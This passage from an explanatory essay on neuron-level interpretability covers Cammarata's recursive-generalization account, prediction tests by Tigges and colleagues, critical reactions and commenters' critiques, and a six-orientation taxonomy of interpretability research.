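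He explains most of the remaining untidy neurons by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new roles from earlier ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy," then "diy," and later "do it yourself," which doesn't contain "iy." Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responded to unrelated things. The weakness of this idea is that a determined observer can find a connection between almost any two things. For example, the famous neuron for cats and cars is now supposed to respond to a V shape that both share.

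Testing predictions guards against invented connections better than telling plausible stories does. In the technical companion to the essay, Tigges and colleagues used their descriptions of neurons to write new text, and some of it activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. That result would be unlikely if they had invented the connection between the descriptions and the neurons.

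One researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings.

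Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent need not conflict, because they measure different things. Cammarata estimates what share of neurons have one main job that a person can name. Someone could name the job of every part in a machine and still not know how the parts work together to produce a particular result. Neither figure is precise, and Cammarata warns against taking his too literally.

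Later replies were more specific. inneratom-ai pointed out that the companion paper had exempted one always-active part of the network when switching off weak neurons. Counting that part, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons, compared with the figure of about 8 percent implied by the paper's headline result. testingthewaters, who admired the work, noted that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether it applies to their models, because the designs are secret. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, paid particular attention to Cammarata's research. This interest suggests that the work has commercial value, but it is not evidence that the hypothesis is true.

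### Six orientations within interpretability

By November 2026, Barez and colleagues had distinguished six orientations among researchers who study model internals. Several of the examples in the table would fit more than one row.

| Orientation | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Improve safety, with proxy tasks to measure progress | DeepMind's program since 2025 |
| Ambitious | Understand the mechanism completely | Cammarata's study of InceptionV1 |
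| Developmental | Describe how models learn | Watching the "diy" neuron grow during training |
| Across time | Find the causes of a model's behavior | Tracing Claude Opus 4.6's Russian answers to mistranslated training examples |
| Introspective | Have models interpret themselves | Natural language autoencoders, which start as copies of the model they describe |
| Automated | Use automation to speed up discovery | AI agents that experiment on neurons |

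These researchers can disagree about what a result means even when they accept the data. When an ordinary probe outperformed a detector built from sparse-autoencoder features, a pragmatic researcher had good reason to use the probe and move on. An ambitious researcher would want to know what information the probe used that the features had lost. The pragmatic researcher's standard is close to that of an evaluator at METR or AISI, who also asks whether a method catches the problem.

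The last two orientations are neither clearly behavioral nor clearly mechanistic. A model's report about itself is an output and may be false like any other, so the survey includes separate procedures for validating such reports. Automated studies can combine both kinds of work. Tigges and colleagues' agents traced some of the connections between neurons, but the researchers also judged each description by whether it predicted which passages would activate the neuron. For that part of the study, they treated a single neuron much as Gray Swan treats a whole model, by choosing inputs and recording the response.
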